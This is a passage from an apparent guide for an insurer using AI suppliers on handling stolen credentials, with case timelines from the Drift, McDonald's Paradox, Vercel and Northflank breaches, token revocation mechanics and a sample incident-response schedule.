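A named person should be responsible for each of the insurer's own lines, and for checking that each of the supplier's proofs arrives. The contract should state what happens if a proof doesn't arrive, such as a refund or the right to leave without a penalty.

A large developer is unlikely to rewrite its terms for a customer that spends $200,000 a year. The insurer should concentrate on breach notice, deletion and liability, which it can't replace with its own controls. It can work around some refusals. If the developer won't cover charges from stolen keys, the insurer can prepay a small amount of credit and leave automatic top-ups off, so that a thief can spend only the balance. If the developer won't promise prompt notice of a breach, the insurer can run a model on its own servers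 for medical claims and use the API for the rest.

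## Responding when credentials or data are stolen

The insurer can write deadlines for breach notices and key cancellation into its contracts. Past breaches show how hard such deadlines are to meet.

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 make a useful test because each has published dates or times. Each began at a different kind of supplier: a website chat agent, a hiring chatbot, an AI tool that an employee had signed up for, and a cloud host. They are not a representative sample, because many companies disclose a breach only when the law, their customers or an outside researcher leaves them little choice, and a theft that nobody noticed has no timeline. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved, which had reason to leave out embarrassing details.

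### The Drift token theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, which stores customer records, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, later entered Drift's cloud environment, and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

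One of them, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published an unusually detailed timeline.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential |
| 13–16 August | He studies how much data there is and how fast he can export it |
| 17 August, 11:11 | He exports the text of all support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
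| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and removes all Salesloft software |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare replaces 104 of its own API tokens, which it found in the stolen text |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells the affected customers |

Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the intruder exported Cloudflare's data. An alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given Cloudflare more than four days to stop the export. The intruder could also have used the 104 API tokens for at least nine days, though Cloudflare found no sign that this happened. Those tokens were in the text of support cases, where customers sometimes paste keys.

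Salesloft failed to protect the tokens, but Cloudflare also accepted some of the blame, writing, "We are responsible for the tools that we select". Cloudflare now advises companies to limit what each supplier's software can reach and which network addresses it can connect from. Salesloft published the addresses that genuine Drift traffic used, so a customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have blocked an intruder connecting from anywhere else. This restriction would not stop someone sending requests from Drift's own servers.

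Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how an intruder tried to use the stolen tokens of Okta, a customer of the breached supplier, and failed. Okta credits its own controls. The company sells identity software and benefits from telling this story, but the case suggests that a deployer can limit the damage from a supplier's failure.

The first notices also understated the problem. Salesloft told customers the breach affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it used Drift, so it investigated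 and found one exposed email account. Workday, which makes personnel software, also checked which of its suppliers used Drift.

Similar thefts followed at Gainsight and Klue, two other suppliers that connect to Salesforce, according to SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026). Poireault (2026) reports in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that the Klue breach affected at least five cybersecurity companies. Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June 2026 and kept its customers informed privately. It made a public statement a week later, after security companies had started publishing reports, according to Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026). A company whose supplier used Klue might have heard nothing until then.

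### The default password at McDonald's hiring chatbot

McDonald's restaurants screened job applicants with Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got into the hiring system with the password "123456". The password belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025). Once inside, they could open other applicants' records by changing a number in the request. Communications of the ACM reports that they could access 64 million sets of records, including home addresses and personality tests.

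Authentication failed first and authorisation second, and Paradox owned both controls. The language model played no part.

Adversa AI's *McDonald’s AI Hiring chatbot Olivia by Paradox.ai Security Incident* reports that on 30 June the researchers emailed McDonald's and Paradox.ai at 17:46 US Eastern time, McDonald's replied at 18:24, and the default login stopped working at 19:31. The repair took an hour and 45 minutes, which is fast, but the account had been open to anyone for about six years. McDonald's could do little except press its supplier. It blamed "a third-party provider", and Paradox's chief legal officer accepted responsibility, saying, "We own this".

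McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records, while Adversa AI counts seven. Paradox would need login records going back to 2019 to rule out earlier access by others. If someone had copied the data, applicants could not have replaced their home addresses or personality test results the way a company replaces a stolen key.

### From an AI tool to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications. At least one of its employees used a work account to sign up for a consumer tool from Context.ai, whose AI agents prepared documents and presentations. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that the employee granted the tool "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so it had no contract under which to demand a breach notice.

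Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment, hired investigators, told one customer, and shut the environment down. It did not realise until 19 April, after Vercel gave it information, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment did not disable those tokens, because only the service that accepts a stolen token can reject it, and here that service was Google's.

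The intruder took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. These are settings that a host passes to a program at startup, and they often include API keys. Vercel encrypted them, but the intruder could decrypt any that the customer had not marked as "sensitive" (Vercel, 2026).

Context.ai lost the tokens, and Vercel let an employee give an outside tool access to everything. Some customers had also left keys in a readable setting, but they are the least to blame because Vercel designed the settings and has since announced stronger defaults.

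Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then searched its logs more widely and found a few more. The wider search also turned up several accounts that somebody appeared to have broken into separately. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after it published the first details.

### Stolen AI keys at Northflank

On 30 October 2026, Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, told customers to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) gives the company's timeline, in which a security alert arrived at 11:43 UTC and engineers applied a first fix to the network at 12:02.

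Those 19 minutes did not protect the keys the intruder already had. Some of these keys were for customers' accounts with AI developers, and Northflank could not cancel them. Each customer had to revoke its keys with the developer that issued them and check its bills for unusual activity. Some customers had already reported unauthorised use. Northflank had not said how the intruder got in or how many customers the breach affected.

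Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers have been harvesting AI access tokens, which they can use or resell. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in October. Greig (2026) explains in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second intruder came in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Notion, which makes workplace software, then announced that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers.

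### How the four cases compare

| | Drift, at Cloudflare | McDonald's | Vercel | Northflank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruder could read | Support cases and 104 API tokens | 64 million sets of records | Customers' keys and settings | Customers' keys and settings |
| Failed control and its owner | Token storage (Salesloft); limits on Drift (Cloudflare) | Sign-in and record permissions (Paradox) | Token storage (Context.ai); limits on outside apps (Vercel) | Secret storage (Northflank) |
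| Who noticed | Salesloft | Outside researchers | Context.ai the intrusion; Vercel its spread | Northflank, through an alert from the security company Wiz |
| Who could cut off access | Salesloft, Salesforce or Cloudflare | Paradox | Google, Vercel or Context.ai | Northflank for its network; customers and AI developers for the keys |
| How long it took | About a week from first login to revocation | 1 hour 45 minutes from the report | About a month from Context.ai's first response to finding the token theft | 19 minutes from alert to first fix; no published time for the keys |

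CoSAI warns that the response to an AI incident stalls if nobody has been assigned to handle detection, containment and repair. Assigning these roles does not solve the problem seen in the Drift and Vercel cases. Cloudflare could have disabled Drift at any moment, and Vercel could have blocked Context.ai's tool, but neither knew that it needed to. A deployer's ability to revoke a token helps little until it learns of the theft, either from someone else or through its own monitoring.

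### Why changing a password may not stop a thief

Changing a stolen password stops the thief from signing in with it again. A token, however, proves that someone has already signed in, so a tool that accepts it does not require a password.

An access token may expire within minutes, but many programs also hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens without making the user sign in again. Suppose access tokens last 15 minutes and refresh tokens last 90 days, and a thief has copied one of each.

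| What the insurer does at 18:30 | When the thief loses access |
|---|---|
| Changes the password | Up to 90 days later, if the service leaves existing tokens valid |
| Revokes the refresh token | By 18:45, when the last access token expires |
| Revokes both, and the tool checks every token with the authorisation server | Immediately |

Only some services cancel existing tokens when the password changes, so the insurer has to check each service. An API key usually still works after all three actions because it is a separate credential. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, advises investigators to trace who granted the access and which program received it, and to check whether the revocation worked. The simplest check is to try the old token and see whether the service refuses it.

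### The response in order

| Step | Can the deployer finish it alone? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke tokens and keys | Only those it issued or can cancel in a supplier's settings | The issuer must cancel the rest |
| 2. Cut the connection | Yes, on its own side | The supplier must remove the intruder from its systems |
| 3. Preserve logs | **No** | The supplier's logs |
| 4. Establish what the thief read | **No** | The date of the theft and the addresses the thief used |
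| 5. Notify | **No** | Facts from the supplier, which must also warn its other customers |
| 6. Replace secrets | Only those it issued | New keys from each outside service |
| 7. Restore | **No** | Evidence that the intruder is out |

Even the first step, canceling the credentials, can depend on their type. Salesloft could invalidate all the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other companies' services with API keys had to cancel each key themselves in those services.

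Revoking a stolen key immediately and accepting the outage is safer than waiting until a replacement is ready, as people often do. Replacement comes later because the thief may also get a new key if it is stored on a supplier's compromised system.

Responders need to attend to the logs before they start cleaning up. The Drift intruder deleted his export jobs, but enough records survived for Cloudflare to reconstruct what he did. Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to ask Salesforce for the exact queries he had run, which the companies might not have been able to see themselves.

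The fourth step includes searching the stolen text for more credentials. Cloudflare wrote tools that scanned for the typical patterns of its own keys and for unusually random strings. Any secrets found belong on the list for the sixth step.

A leaked key can lead to another breach if nobody revokes it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, gateway software that connects programs to many AI models. Nobody had revoked a leaked master key, and attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious version of the software. That version stole its users' credentials and installed a backdoor. Stolen keys need to be revoked even if the affected project is deleted. Vercel warned its customers that stolen secrets may still give access to their other systems after they delete their projects or accounts.

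Restoring the service can take longer than the rest of the response. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections to other services still missing. Cloudflare, which had disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, reconnected them methodically, with new secrets and stricter controls.

### A Friday evening at the insurer

Suppose the insurer uses a developer's API and has also let the developer's service fetch claims files from the insurer's document store. The developer holds a refresh token for that connection. At 18:00 on a Friday, the developer emails the insurer that someone has copied customers' tokens.

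If the email goes to a manager who has left for the weekend, nobody may read it until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. The insurer should give its suppliers an address that calls an engineer at any hour. With that in place, the evening could go as follows:

- **18:10:** The engineer revokes the developer's access to the document store in the insurer's own authorisation server. She also disables the insurer's API key in the developer's console. The email mentions only tokens, but after the Drift case it would be unwise to trust the first description of what the thief took.
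- **18:15:** She disables the account that the connection used and blocks the application's traffic to the API. The assistant stops, and handlers on the evening shift go back to reading files themselves.
- **18:30:** The last 15-minute access token has expired. She tries the old credentials to confirm that both services refuse them, and calls the developer's emergency number if the API key still works.
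- **18:45:** She copies the logs from the identity provider, document store and application to storage that her own account can't alter. She asks the developer to keep its logs and to send the date of the theft, the thief's addresses and a list of requests made with the insurer's key.
- **20:30:** The document store's log shows 1,200 files going to an unfamiliar address on Thursday between 02:10 and 02:14. Only the developer can tell whether the thief also used the API key.
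- **21:00:** The privacy officer starts the notice to the regulator. To be safe, she counts the GDPR's 72 hours from the developer's email, which gives a deadline of 18:00 on Monday. Other staff begin listing the customers named in the files.
- **Saturday:** The team searches the 1,200 files for passwords and keys, and finds the login for a repair garage's website in an old email. The garage has to change it.
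- **Monday or later:** The developer confirms in writing that the intruder is out and explains how it knows. The insurer creates a new API key and reconnects the document store with access to motor claims only, and only from the developer's published addresses. Medical claims stay disconnected until the investigation ends.

The engineer needs authority to stop the assistant without first getting an executive's approval. A false alarm would leave the insurer without the assistant for an evening, but a delay could give an intruder time to copy data. The Drift intruder copied Cloudflare's support cases in only three minutes. CoSAI's sample plan for agents lets the incident commander order an immediate halt after a safety violation, with a response time measured in seconds.

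The insurer could do almost everything in the first half hour without outside help because it controlled the authorisation server and could disable its own key. If it had bought a finished product, the vendor might have held the API key and run the application. The engineer could still have revoked the product's access to the claims files and blocked staff from signing in, but she would have had to call the vendor about the rest.

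### What a rehearsal should measure

CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident, and separate tests of coordination with suppliers. Talking through an incident can reveal that nobody has the developer's emergency number, but not that a revoked token still works, so the insurer should also revoke real credentials in a test system and time how long they take to stop working. The targets below are illustrative.

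| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time until someone with authority to act reads the supplier's notice | 15 minutes, at any hour |
| Time until the last stolen credential fails when tested | 30 minutes after that |
| Credentials in use that the insurer's inventory had missed | None |
| Time until the supplier delivers logs that the insurer can read | 4 hours |
| Time to list the customers named in a sample of 1,000 files | 24 hours |
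| Time to replace a key in every program that uses it | One working day |
| Time the claims department can work without the assistant | Two weeks |

The second measure should record the time taken to cancel the last credential, not the average. If the insurer cancelled nine credentials in ten minutes but discovered the tenth on Monday morning, the thief would have had access all weekend. The two-week target allows for an outage slightly longer than Drift's.

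The most realistic test would start with a message from the supplier on a Friday evening. The supplier's security team would agree to this in advance, but nobody would warn the insurer's engineers. The insurer should run the test at least once while the person who knows the system best is on holiday.
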